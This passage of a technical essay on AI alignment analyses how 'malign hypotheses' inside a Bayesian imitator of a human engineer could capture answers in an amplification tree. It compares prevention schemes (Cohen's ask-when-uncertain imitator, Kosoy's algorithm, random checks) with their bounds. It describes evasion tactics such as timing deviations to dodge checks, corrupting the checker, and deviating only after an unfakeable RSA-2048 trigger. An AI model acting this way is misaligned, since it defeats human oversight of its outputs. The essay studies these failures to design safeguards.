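The last row comes from Christiano's question about whether an intended model "slightly" longer than the malign ones would be longer by 0.01% or by 0.00000001%. For a trillion-bit model, 0.01% corresponds to 100 million captured answers and 0.00000001% to 100.

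There is probably more than one malign program, and each could use up only one answer of such a budget. Christiano pointed out that if a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, around 2¹⁰⁰ malign programs are at most as long as the true hypothesis, because each can carry up to 100 extra bits. Those bits could specify when to deviate, so a designer has to allow for something close to the full budget.

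The number of captured answers still grows slowly compared with the ratio. Squaring a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ only doubles the number, from 100 to 200. An arrangement that can tolerate 200 captured answers works whether Cohen's negative gap or Christiano's example is closer to the truth. The effort needed to prevent every captured answer, however, can grow in proportion to the ratio. So if an arrangement can tolerate some captured answers, whether the gap is positive or negative matters much less than whether it is hundreds of bits or millions.

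With a gap of a million bits, the malign hypotheses could capture all 1,000 calls about the dam and still have nearly all of their budget left. If there were a billion checked answers instead, they could capture at most 0.1% of them.

The requirement is harder to meet if the human's answers vary. With a gap of a million bits, the imitator would need to give 100 million answers before the limit on the average shift fell to the level it reaches after 10,000 answers with a gap of 100 bits.

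## Why not prevent every deviation instead of tolerating a few?

A single captured answer at the top of the tree is enough for the city to build an unsafe dam, so an imitator that allows none would be better. One way to build it is to ask the real engineer whenever the hypotheses disagree. If every hypothesis that still has weight predicts the same answer, the true one does too, so with a deterministic human that answer must be right. If they disagree, the engineer's answer eliminates the ones that were wrong. A malign hypothesis can then never capture an answer, and it can cause at most one question before the engineer's answer eliminates it.

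Learning theorists call this "knows what it knows" learning. *Reliable prediction*, a 2016 wiki page, illustrates it with 100 experts who predict a human's answers. The learner gives a prediction only when all the experts with good records nearly agree, and otherwise asks the human. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* applies the same rule to a group of predictors in which one is good and the rest may be "arbitrarily evil". Christiano had suggested searching for questions on which the predictors disagree and asking the human to answer them. But an evil predictor could then choose what the human reads by disagreeing on a question that does harm when asked. The revised scheme asks the human only questions that come up anyway.

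### How the imitator decides when to ask

Real humans vary in their answers, so their hypotheses rarely agree exactly and a single answer may eliminate none of them. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues handles this with a parameter α, a small number that the designer chooses. At each step:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything heavier.
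2. For each possible answer, it finds the lowest probability that any of these top hypotheses assigns.
3. It gives each answer with that lowest probability, and asks the human with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose α is 0.1 and four hypotheses have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The lightest has only 5% of the total, so the imitator ignores it and keeps the other three. Now suppose there are only two top hypotheses, one that the engineer approves 90% of drawings and one that the engineer approves 30%. The imitator then approves with probability 0.3, rejects with probability 0.1 and asks the engineer with probability 0.6.

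As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the probability that the imitator gives an answer on its own is never higher than the probability that the human would give it. Malign hypotheses can lower the imitator's probability but can't raise it.

Malign hypotheses still keep a little influence, because lowering the probability of one answer makes the imitator more likely to ask the human, who may then give the other answer. Suppose the engineer is equally likely to answer yes or no, and a malign hypothesis predicts yes with probability 0.9. The imitator says yes with probability 0.5, says no with probability 0.1 and asks the engineer with probability 0.4. The engineer's replies split evenly, so the overall probability of yes is 0.7 instead of 0.5. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen described a shift of this kind as the way a malign hypothesis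 might still gain something after it has otherwise lost.

The shift can at most double an answer's probability on a given question. If the human gives an answer with probability p, the imitator gives it unaided with probability at most p, and asking the human adds at most another p. If the engineer would call the leaking rock tight once in a thousand times, that answer would therefore come up at most twice in a thousand times. An imitator that draws a hypothesis at random might give it 99% of the time until the malign hypotheses had lost enough weight.

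### What the theorems guarantee

Asking the human every time would also be perfectly safe, so the method is interesting only if the questions become rare. Write θ for the probability of asking at a given step, |A| for the number of possible answers, and w for the true hypothesis's share of the whole prior. Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits the sum of the cubes of θ over all steps, in expectation, to

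|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Under this limit, the imitator can keep asking questions forever, but its rate of asking has to fall towards zero. For example, if the chance of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes of those chances would add up to about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask roughly 2,000 questions in its first million steps and continue asking after that.

By Theorem 2, a true hypothesis with starting weight w stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. It can drop out only if its weight falls below α. The inverse of its weight starts at 1/w and never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. To cap this chance at 1%, a designer must set α to a hundredth of w, which requires an estimate of w. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general guidance for estimating it.

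Theorem 5 limits the probability of a bad event, such as the collapse of a dam, when the imitator is in charge. It applies if the world reacts in the same way to an action whether the human or the imitator chose it, and if the true hypothesis stays in the top set. The limit goes to zero as the event's probability with the human in charge throughout goes to zero, but extremely slowly. With two possible answers, w = 0.5, α = 0.005 and 1,000 steps, it falls below 1 only for events that the human would cause with a probability of less than about 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰⁰. The theorem therefore establishes that such a limit exists, but the limit is too weak to rely on in practice.

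The bound on questions is also very large. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w. For w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and α = w/100, it is about 10¹²⁸. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better proof would lower it.

The paper's travel-agent simulation went far better than the theorem requires. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the 32,768 steps, so the average of 487 questions per run covers about 4% of those steps. Clients would quit if the recommendations fitted some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than their own, but none did. After 1,000 steps of one run, the top hypotheses still gave one recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest. If all the hypotheses started with equal weight, Theorem 1 would have allowed the sum it bounds to reach about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be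 a useful limit for a run of this length.

None of the half-million hypotheses was malign, though. Each applied the same probabilities to a client every time, so none could behave well for 10,000 steps and then deviate. The experiment shows that the imitator quickly learns a person's tastes, which is the easier part of the job.

To make prevention more practical, Cohen and colleagues suggest first training on many consecutive human answers. If half of the hypotheses by weight confidently predict the wrong answer, one human answer nearly doubles the weight of the true hypothesis. This could quickly remove most crude hypotheses, which are the reason w may be as small as 2^(−10¹⁴). But malign hypotheses predict the training answers correctly, so ε/δ stays the same. In the 2021 thread, Cohen expected the true hypothesis's weight to end up near δ/ε.

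### One question for each malign hypothesis

Christiano opened the thread with a case in which any algorithm has to ask many questions. There are N hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses give the same catastrophic action and only the true one gives a different action. On each of the other decisions, a single bad hypothesis differs from the rest, which all give the correct action. Every decision therefore has one hypothesis that disagrees with all the others, so the imitator can't tell which decision is the dangerous one and has to ask the human about all N.

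A majority vote would handle the same N decisions with no questions beforehand and would get exactly one wrong. Skipping the questions is well worth one error if the error is in a check on a single borehole, but the vote is worthless if the error is in the verdict on the dam.

Cohen agreed that the number of questions must be at least proportional to 1/w in such cases. Kosoy then proposed an algorithm for which this number depends mainly on ε/δ. It assumes yes-or-no questions, a deterministic human, and a designer who knows a lower limit δ on the true hypothesis's prior weight and an upper limit ε on the malign weight. The imitator starts by discarding every hypothesis with prior weight below δ. It then gives an answer only if the surviving hypotheses that support it outweigh those that support the other answer by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis supports the other answer. Otherwise,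 it asks the human.

The margin of ε keeps the malign hypotheses from changing the result, because removing them all would leave the same answer in the lead. In the earlier example, malign hypotheses with 6% of the weight tipped a majority vote to 51%. Kosoy's imitator would ask the human in that case, because the lead of two percentage points is smaller than the malign weight.

The number of questions has two parts:

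- While the total surviving weight is much greater than ε, the imitator asks only when the two sides are nearly equal. Each reply removes about half of the weight, so this takes on the order of log(1/ε) questions.
- Once the total is down to about ε, each question still removes at least one hypothesis, and each hypothesis weighs at least δ. That can take another ε/δ questions or so.

The total is O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ), where O means "up to a constant factor". Christiano accepted that this answered the question for a Bayesian imitator of a deterministic human. If the human's answers vary, malign hypotheses can make many small shifts. Christiano expected something like O(ε²/δ²) in that case, but gave no proof.

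Kosoy's algorithm also relies on the assumption that an imitator with only harmless hypotheses would be safe. Kosoy found this plausible but wanted a formal justification. Earlier in the thread, Kosoy had pointed out that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

With a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, prevention may require about 2¹⁰⁰ questions. An engineer would need 4 × 10²² years to answer them at one per second. If Christiano's guess for a variable human is right, the number is nearer 2²⁰⁰. A majority vote with a deterministic human would result in at most 100 captured answers. Each extra bit in the gap between the program lengths doubles the number of questions prevention may require but adds only one captured answer to the vote's limit. This difference is the main reason to look for a way to divide tasks into low-stakes steps, where a small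 number of wrong answers does little harm.

Preventing every deviation may also require more computation. Christiano expected efficient learning algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time, whereas an imitator that looks for disagreement between hypotheses must run every plausible one, which could multiply the work by ε/δ. Kosoy hoped that a modest population of neural networks, trained from different random starting points, could replace the full set of plausible hypotheses. Hubinger replied in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. If so, their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

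### How much a few captured answers would save

Many arrangements lie between preventing every capture and following the majority. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, works out how many times a learner must say "I don't know" if it may also make k mistakes. With n equally weighted hypotheses and no mistakes allowed, it may have to say so n − 1 times.

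Allowing one mistake greatly reduces how often the learner must say "I don't know". The learner follows the majority if fewer than √n hypotheses disagree with it, and otherwise says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" before the first mistake eliminates at least √n hypotheses, so there can be at most √n of them. If the learner follows the majority and is wrong, fewer than √n hypotheses remain. It can then say "I don't know" whenever they disagree, for a total of at most 2√n. With k mistakes allowed, the same method needs at most (k + 1)n^(1/(k+1)).

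For 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, this gives:

| Captured answers allowed | Most questions to the human before acting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | 134 million |
| 4 | 5.2 million |
| 9 | 10,240 |
| 19 | 640 |
| 100 | 0 |

An arrangement that could survive nine captured answers would therefore need about 10,000 questions. One engineer answering 40 per working day could finish them in a year. For the dam, this looks much better than either extreme.

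However, Sayedi and colleagues assume that the learner finds out the right answer every time, even when it made a prediction. The table counts only the questions that someone must answer before the imitator acts, so the engineer would still have to check all the other answers afterwards. Complete prevention doesn't need those later checks, because when all the hypotheses agree there is nothing to learn. Christiano's *An open theoretical question relevant to AI control* considers a system that answers 100,000 questions a day when a human has time to answer only one of them. If a thousand or so equally likely models each make one peculiar prediction, Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. The number of bad days is then roughly proportional to the number of bad models, as is the number of questions someone must answer in advance under complete prevention.

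Complete prevention also depends more heavily on realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the best possible strategy for any set of hypotheses under this assumption. They also studied the case in which even the best hypothesis is wrong on up to l questions. For some sets of hypotheses, any learner must then make at least l mistakes unless it keeps saying "I don't know" forever.

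More recent work avoids listing and weighing hypotheses about the human. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can consult a mentor and tries to keep the total chance of catastrophe close to the mentor's own. They assume that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the present one. Even so, they prove that in general an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, both the extra risk and the rate of asking can go to zero over time.

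The argument depends heavily on the assumption about similar situations. In a borehole log, one changed digit can be the difference between tight rock and leaking rock, so "similar" has to mean similar in the respects that matter for safety. Plaut and colleagues require only that some suitable measure of similarity exists, and their algorithm doesn't need its details. But nobody has shown that one exists for the range of written questions that a tree of imitated engineers would produce.

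### Would malign hypotheses deviate at the same moments?

Cohen thought Christiano's hard case was far-fetched because it needs malign hypotheses that deviate one at a time. Some decisions are much more valuable to an attacker than others, so many malign hypotheses should deviate on the same ones, and a single question would eliminate them together. If a tenth of the remaining malign weight deviated each time, about 660 questions would reduce the ratio of malign to true weight from 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If a single malign hypothesis had 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the true one, one question would eliminate it.

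If malign hypotheses spread out their deviations, they would use up the human's patience, which would help whichever of them remained. But a hypothesis that deviates early is eliminated, so it gains nothing. Cohen compared the hypotheses that go first to soldiers who charge to certain death so that those behind them can win, and asked which would volunteer.

Christiano answered that a competent malign hypothesis wouldn't deviate when doing so was almost sure to trigger a question if it could deviate at a moment less likely to trigger one. Suppose the operators are willing to ask a billion questions and there are a billion competent malign hypotheses. If the billionth-best opportunity went unguarded, one of the hypotheses should have taken it, so the operators must expect to lose at least the value of that opportunity. With two billion hypotheses, some of the best two billion opportunities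 must have at most an even chance of triggering a question, and the expected loss is at least half the value of the worst of those. Christiano admitted that this argument wasn't fully formal.

Cohen replied that the imitator doesn't have to decide in advance which moments to guard, because the deviation itself causes the disagreement that triggers a question. If α is low enough, no moment is unguarded, and a malign hypothesis's only chance is that the operators eventually tire of answering and raise α. Cohen also cared about the long-run share of steps that need a question, rather than the total number of questions. So Cohen and Christiano differ partly over how many questions the operators will answer. Cohen is right that no opportunity is unguarded if the operators will keep answering indefinitely, but if they can answer only a fixed number of questions, Christiano's argument applies, and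 2¹⁰⁰ malign hypotheses could require more answers than any city could provide.

Hubinger asked why the malign hypotheses couldn't coordinate, for instance by behaving well until the true hypothesis had dropped out of the top set. Cohen answered that the true hypothesis never drops out if α is low enough, and that hypotheses built to cooperate would need longer programs and so start with less weight. Another commenter, Ofer, suggested that they might cooperate without an agreement if each would rather see another malign hypothesis take control than have the operators end the experiment. Cohen expected few to have this preference, because a world run by an agent with unrelated goals would probably contain almost nothing they valued.

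### What happens while the imitator waits

All these algorithms assume that asking is safe. A doctor's or an engineer's assistant can usually wait for an answer, but some decisions can't wait. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* notes that the predictors might disagree at a bad time, and suggests predicting which questions will come up and settling the contentious ones early. But the search for such questions must be fairly weak, because a powerful one could find a question that the malign predictors had in effect designed for the human to read.

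Christiano worried about a larger failure, in which all the systems that rely on this method stop to ask at the same time. Copies of one imitator share the same hypotheses, so an event that makes those hypotheses disagree could stop every copy together, and malign hypotheses could time their disagreement for an emergency. In a flood, the city might have a thousand imitated engineers waiting for one real engineer. Kosoy's answer was to begin with a single AI project that would work out how to organize the world, and to leave coordinating huge numbers of systems to that project. This reduces the number of systems that can stop at the same time but doesn't help someone who wants a large tree of imitations from the start.

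### Why a tree of N calls may need an error near 1/N

Amplification makes prevention even harder. If each of the 1,000 calls about the dam independently had a 0.1% chance of a captured answer, the chance of at least one would be 63%. To reduce that to 1%, the chance per call would have to be about one in 100,000. In general, if one wrong answer anywhere is enough to ruin the result, the chance of error per call must be a small fraction of 1/N, where N is the number of calls.

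Christiano's version of the problem uses relative error. Suppose the imitator may make any answer up to 1 + η times as likely as the human would. The probability of a sequence of answers is the product of each answer's probability given the earlier ones, so a sequence of N answers can become up to (1 + η)ᴺ times as likely. With η = 1% and 1,000 calls, a disastrous sequence could become about 21,000 times as likely. With η = 1/N, the factor stays below 2.72 however large the tree is.

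A single bad answer can easily pass up the tree. In *(An open theoretical question relevant to AI control.)*, a person estimates how many 100-digit binary primes there are by asking how many start with each possible sequence of digits, and the copies that answer split their questions the same way. If one copy far down the tree returns an absurdly large number, the copies above add it to their totals, and the final estimate is absurd too.

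Christiano suspected that the number of questions to the human must grow at least as fast as 1/η. A tree of a million calls would then need about a million human answers in total before anyone could trust it, even if the prior ratio were small. Cohen doubted that much better was possible, or that a tree could work with an η larger than about 1/N. Cohen's results don't yet allow η to be made that small, and Cohen was 75% confident that this was due to the method of proof and not the algorithm. Christiano wondered whether the imitator could do better by also learning from how the human would have behaved elsewhere in the tree, but had not worked this out.

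The requirement is less severe if not every wrong answer reaches the top of the tree. If a tree of a million calls could survive any 100 captured answers, one in 10,000 of its answers could be wrong. A majority vote would keep the number of wrong answers within that limit at a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, provided the human checked each answer before the imitator gave the next.

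## When does the limit fail to hold?

The limit on captured answers assumes checks that the city's engineer can't make, since checking all 1,000 answers in the tree would take about as much work as assessing the dam without help. It also assumes that the imitator updates its weights between answers, that the true hypothesis is on its list, and that the captured answers don't change how the human behaves. Amplification makes all of these assumptions harder to meet. Some of the resulting problems are easy to quantify, and some can be at least partly fixed.

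### Checking a random sample

Suppose the engineer checks each answer with probability x, and a random draw made after the imitator has answered decides which ones. The imitator updates its weights only after a check. Let fₜ be the share of the surviving weight that deviates on question t. The chance of a captured answer is fₜ whether or not the engineer checks it, but the deviation budget now limits the sum of fₜ over the checked questions only. Every question has the same chance x of entering that sum, so

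x × (expected value of f₁ + f₂ + …) ≤ B,

and the expected number of captured answers is at most B/x. For B = 69.3 and x = 1%, this is about 6,900. The same reasoning raises the limit for a majority vote from 100 to 10,000 in expectation.

In a 2018 forum exchange about amplification, Christiano said that if someone evaluates a random fraction x of the decisions, the same bound holds with 1/x times more regret. Regret is how much worse a learner does than the best hypothesis it considers. When the best hypothesis never errs, regret is the number of errors the learner makes.

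A single malign hypothesis with nearly all the weight could deviate on every question and capture an average of 100 answers by the first check. It would have a 37% chance of capturing 100 answers without a check and a 1% chance of capturing 460.

The choice of which answers to check has to be unpredictable. If the engineer checks answers only on Fridays, a malign hypothesis can deviate from Monday to Thursday without penalty. The checks also have to continue for as long as the imitator is in use, because B/x grows without limit as x goes to zero. Christiano said in the same exchange that once training stopped, a system could perform arbitrarily badly until someone gave it corrective data, which would usually be impossible after a catastrophe.

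In Christiano's plan, an amplified group of copies does the checking instead of a person. Checks then take far fewer resources, but the copies share the imitator's malign hypotheses, which could give the same false answer again during the check. The calculation above requires the real engineer to do the checking.

The imitator can also ask for checks more often when its hypotheses are more divided. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) consider N equally weighted hypotheses, one of which is always right, and a learner that follows the majority. If a share m of the surviving hypotheses disagrees with the majority, the learner asks for a check with probability 1/log₂(1/m). It always asks when the vote is tied, asks half of the time when a quarter disagree, and asks one time in ten when one in 1,024 disagrees. It never asks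 when they all agree. Castro and colleagues prove that the expected number of mistakes is still at most log₂ N, the same bound as for a learner that asks for a check every time.

For 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, that is 100 captured answers instead of 10,000. When all the malign hypotheses deviate together, the true hypothesis is the only one that disagrees. Its share is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the learner triggers a check one time in 100, and the malign hypotheses capture 100 answers on average. They would capture one if the engineer checked everything. The rule therefore makes this mild case as bad as the worst case, though it doesn't make the worst case any worse.

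To use this rule, the imitator must know what every hypothesis would predict, and crude but harmless hypotheses will trigger many of the checks. Castro and colleagues also study learners without a perfect hypothesis. The number of checks then grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, if one hypothesis is expected to beat all the others by a fixed margin on every question. Malign hypotheses break that condition because they match the true one on almost every question. In the worst case, the number of checks must grow in proportion to the number of questions.

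### When a whole tree runs before the next update

The copies work fast, so all 1,000 calls about the dam may finish before the engineer checks anything. One malign hypothesis can then capture every answer in the tree.

If the engineer then checks each answer with probability 1%, they will check ten of the 1,000 captured answers on average. The chance that they check none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so they will almost certainly notice the capture. But the check eliminates only the hypotheses that took part, and others can capture the next tree. The whole tree now works like one long answer. If the imitator draws one hypothesis for each tree, the budget allows about 69 wholly captured trees in expectation, or 69,300 captured answers, which is ten times as many as when the imitator updates between calls.

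A malign hypothesis can also capture just the final call, which gives the verdict on the dam. The engineer then notices only one time in 100, and the budget allows about 6,900 false verdicts. Capturing the final call takes far fewer captured answers than taking over whole trees, and does far more harm. A city that builds one dam in a generation would probably never catch the hypothesis responsible.

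The engineer should therefore check important calls more often. Suppose the ten checks per tree consist of the verdict every time, three of the 27 topics and six of the 972 narrow questions, with the topics and narrow questions chosen at random. If malign hypotheses deviate on one call per tree, the limits on expected captured answers are:

| Captured call | Limit if every call has a 1% chance of a check | Chance of a check when weighted | Limit when weighted |
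|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict | 6,930 | 100% | 69 |
| One topic | 6,930 | 11% | 624 |
| One narrow question | 6,930 | 0.6% | about 11,200 |

More generally, if a captured answer to some call does harm h and the engineer checks that call with probability x, the expected total harm is at most B times the largest value of h/x. For a fixed number of checks, this limit is smallest when x is proportional to h, because malign hypotheses then can't do more expected harm by targeting one call over another. But this requires knowing each call's harm in advance, and underestimating it tenfold for a single call can raise the limit tenfold.

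Checking the verdict every time protects only the call that produces the verdict. The engineer gets the same 27 topic reports as the copy at the top, so if one is false, the engineer may well reach the same false verdict. A check also doesn't help with this dam if the city has already started to build.

### Points for trivial details

The predictor in Christiano's *Online guarantees and AI control* gains points on trivial details and uses them to offset the points it loses on false predictions. If there are more such details than important decisions, it can get every important decision wrong.

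In a Bayesian imitator, these points have an exact value. Suppose the engineer writes "approx." before 60% of estimates and "about" before the rest. The best honest hypothesis on the imitator's list doesn't account for this habit and gives each word 50%, while a malign hypothesis gives the right probabilities. Each estimate then adds 0.02 on average to the logarithm of the malign hypothesis's weight relative to the honest one. A confident lie, which gives the engineer's real answer 1% where the honest hypothesis gives it 99%, lowers that logarithm by ln 99, or 4.6. The malign hypothesis can therefore produce one such lie for every 228 estimates, indefinitely, without losing weight overall. If every answer in a tree contained an estimate, that would be about four lies per tree.

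This can't go on if the true hypothesis is on the list, because it also gives "approx." 60%. A malign hypothesis can then gain on it only by luck. If the human gives answer a with probability p(a) and the malign hypothesis predicts it with probability q(a), that answer multiplies the malign hypothesis's relative weight by q(a)/p(a). The average of this factor is

Σ p(a) × q(a)/p(a) = Σ q(a) = 1,

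as in a fair bet. Statisticians call a quantity like this a test martingale: it starts at 1, is never negative, and on average neither rises nor falls. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) gives the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities as an example.

In a series of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half, as *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains. More generally, the chance of ever multiplying it by K is at most 1/K. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces this result, Ville's inequality, to 1939. The chance that a malign hypothesis ever gains enough weight for one confident lie is therefore at most 1 in 99, and the chance that it gains enough for ten is at most about 1 in 10²⁰. The same bounds apply to the combined weight of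 all the malign hypotheses, however many there are.

Whether the true hypothesis can realistically be on the list depends on what the imitator has to imitate. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* points out that an imitator can be bigger than the human it models. But Cohen and colleagues concede that there will always be some mismatch between a computational model and the real person. They find it plausible that if the best available approximation rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they have no proof. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* reports that in some known cases a Bayesian predictor without the true hypothesis "may fail very badly".

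Distillation makes the assumption much harder to satisfy. Kosoy noted in the 2021 thread that after enough rounds, the group to be imitated is too complex to simulate exactly. Keeping the dam's 1,000 calls separate avoids this problem, because each copy imitates only one person. Kosoy expected to handle the general case with infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can describe only the parts of the world that the available computing power can model. Such a hypothesis wouldn't have to predict the engineer's choice between "approx." and "about". At the time, this was an idea about how a proof might go.

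Christiano proposes fixing this by requiring the predictor to do about as well as any simple modification of itself, such as a human who can consult it. If a predictor made up for false answers on important decisions with good guesses about trivial details, a human could use its guesses for the details and ordinary judgment for the decisions, and would score better than the predictor alone. A predictor that meets the requirement therefore can't offset false answers in this way.

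A Bayesian imitator could get a similar effect from a composite hypothesis, which copies the malign hypothesis on the engineer's choice of words and the honest one on everything else. The composite predicts the wording as well as the malign hypothesis does but never lies, so each lie lowers the malign hypothesis's probability relative to the composite's. But the composite's program must contain both hypotheses and a rule for telling important predictions from trivial ones. If this makes it a million bits longer than the malign program, the malign hypothesis can tell about 150,000 confident lies before the composite overtakes it. Christiano called this approach "unsatisfying" and didn't propose a rule for recognizing important decisions.

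### When captured answers influence the human

When a captured answer passes up the tree, the errors that follow from it don't count toward the limit. For example, the copy in charge of seepage might read that the leaking rock is tight and conclude that the foundations are sound. The real engineer would have concluded the same from that false information, so the conclusion is not a captured answer.

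The engineer also needs to check questions from the tree itself, including any false information in them. Cohen and colleagues describe a result by Ross and Bagnell about tasks with T steps. If an imitator errs at a rate of ε in situations the human reaches, its error in the situations it reaches itself is at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because an early mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations and then more mistakes. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a million, the bound is 1, whereas adding up the errors would give 0.001. Checks on the engineer's ordinary work could miss most of the added error.

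Cohen and colleagues' limit on bad events depends on a condition they call fairness, which lets the human react to what the imitator does but not to the fact that the imitator did it. An engineer who reads a false report would react the same way whoever wrote it, so the condition still holds, but it fails if the engineer trusts a report because a machine with a good record produced it. In the 2021 thread, Kosoy warned that a user taking an action and an AI taking the same action are different physical events, and that an attack might exploit the difference.

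Even running the imitator could have such effects. A commenter in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* notes that a malign hypothesis might attack through the physical side effects of its computation, without ever giving a false answer. The best defence the commenter knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them.

A captured answer could also corrupt the checks. If a well-written false report convinces the engineer that the rock is tight, the engineer will say so when checking related answers. The malign hypotheses then lose no weight, because they correctly predicted those answers. Another commenter in the thread described an extreme case in which all the malign hypotheses deviate at once and kill the human. Later requests for help get no reply, and the imitator eventually settles on a model in which the human always meant to stop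 answering. In Cohen and colleagues' design, this can happen only if the true hypothesis has dropped out of the top set.

The engineer can guard against some of this by answering each checked question before seeing the imitator's answer. That answer then can't bias the check, but false reports the engineer read earlier still can.

*Online guarantees and AI control* describes a related choice in how to train the predictor. The predictor can choose the best answer for a score it treats as fixed, or it can also account for how its answer might change the score. The second kind of predictor has an incentive to influence the person who scores it. Christiano thought the first kind was usually easier to guarantee and more useful for controlling AI.

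### Does a trained network weigh hypotheses at all?

A Bayesian imitator keeps every hypothesis that the data haven't ruled out, but machine learning usually produces a single network. In *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, Poland and Hutter liken ordinary training with a penalty against overfitting to a search for the one hypothesis that best combines simplicity with a good fit to the data. The user then relies on that hypothesis alone.

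An imitator like this has little protection against malign hypotheses that take turns deviating. Poland and Hutter prove that its total squared error can be of order 1/w, whereas that of a full Bayesian mixture is at most ln(1/w). For w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, 1/w is about 10³⁰ and ln(1/w) is about 69.

Hubinger first responded to Cohen's post, "I think you've just assumed the entire inner alignment problem away". Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its designers trained it for. Hubinger withdrew the comment after learning that the Bayesian updating in the paper represents the training process, not the trained network. He still thought most of the danger lay in the ways that real training differs from Bayesian updating.

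Real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network to reduce its errors on a sample of the data. Hubinger expected a local search like this to be more efficient than weighing a huge set of hypotheses, whatever the amount of computing power. This search finds only the easiest network to reach that behaves well, so if that network is malign, it doesn't help that a correct one exists but is harder to reach.

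Kosoy disagreed with this framing, arguing that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian updating in one respect, which is that it can learn from a reasonable amount of data for a rich enough prior. Kosoy therefore saw no sharp line between the two. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but doubted that anyone could derive error bounds from it.

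Cohen thought a single network might weigh hypotheses internally, since an intelligent predictor has to form and compare several hypotheses to do science, or even to understand an ambiguous remark. Hubinger accepted that gradient descent could find a network that does science. But if a malign agent inside the network does the weighing, it can use the results to choose when to give a malign answer, and nothing makes it give the answer most hypotheses support.

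In the 2018 exchange, Christiano said that all the evidence up to then was consistent with trained networks achieving a regret bound in practice, as long as they kept training on new data. That evidence is about average performance. A network that deviates once in a million answers has an excellent average, but that average doesn't show whether it will deviate 69 times in total or 10³⁰ times.

Kosoy proposed training a network to detect when its predictions are uncertain. The network would train on artificial worlds drawn at random from a simplicity prior, with rewards for good predictions and no penalty for querying the user. If the real world were also a typical draw from that prior, the network couldn't distinguish it from the training worlds. Testing the network in n artificial worlds, each for as long as it would eventually be used, would reduce its chance of failure to about 1/n.

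Hubinger doubted that a competitive system could remain so ignorant. Any text from the internet would help it work out the year and whether it was in use yet. It could also wait for a signal that testers can't fake, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. If it deviated only after seeing those factors, no number of tests would reveal the deviation, because testers who can't factor the number can't include its factors in a test. Kosoy replied that this is an objection to realizability, because the real world would then not be a typical draw from the prior. Hubinger agreed, given Kosoy's definition of realizability, but seriously questioned whether the assumption was practical.

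### Training a system to stay close to an imitator

Developers often want a system that does better than an imitation of people, so they train it to earn rewards and limit its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the imitator, hoping that it will stay close to human behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail. Bayesian prediction ensures that the imitator assigns a reasonable probability to whatever the human does, but the imitator may also assign more than a negligible probability to things the human would never do.

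For every hypothesis about the human, another program behaves identically until some simple event first happens, then does whatever earns the most reward. If this program is Δ bits longer, it has at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight, and no data from before the event can reduce that share. An imitator that draws a hypothesis at random would rarely pick such a program when Δ is large. But a system that searches for high rewards can adopt the program's behavior with only about Δ bits of divergence, however safe the human is. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

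The experiment used Mixtral, a language model, as the imitator. A system trained from it played a teacher and was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. Its divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation was limited to 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, and an empty reply reliably received half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence, and staying silent added very little. Another language model compared conversations and rated the original model's teacher above this one 89% of the time. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, so the experiment tests only part of the theory, but it shows that a system can learn simple behavior that real teachers would hardly ever show, even under a small divergence limit.

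The proposed fix is to measure divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, that imitator doesn't overstate the probability of any action, so a system that stays close to it is at least as close to the human. The system would sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and Cohen and colleagues don't yet know how to build a practical approximation of that imitator.

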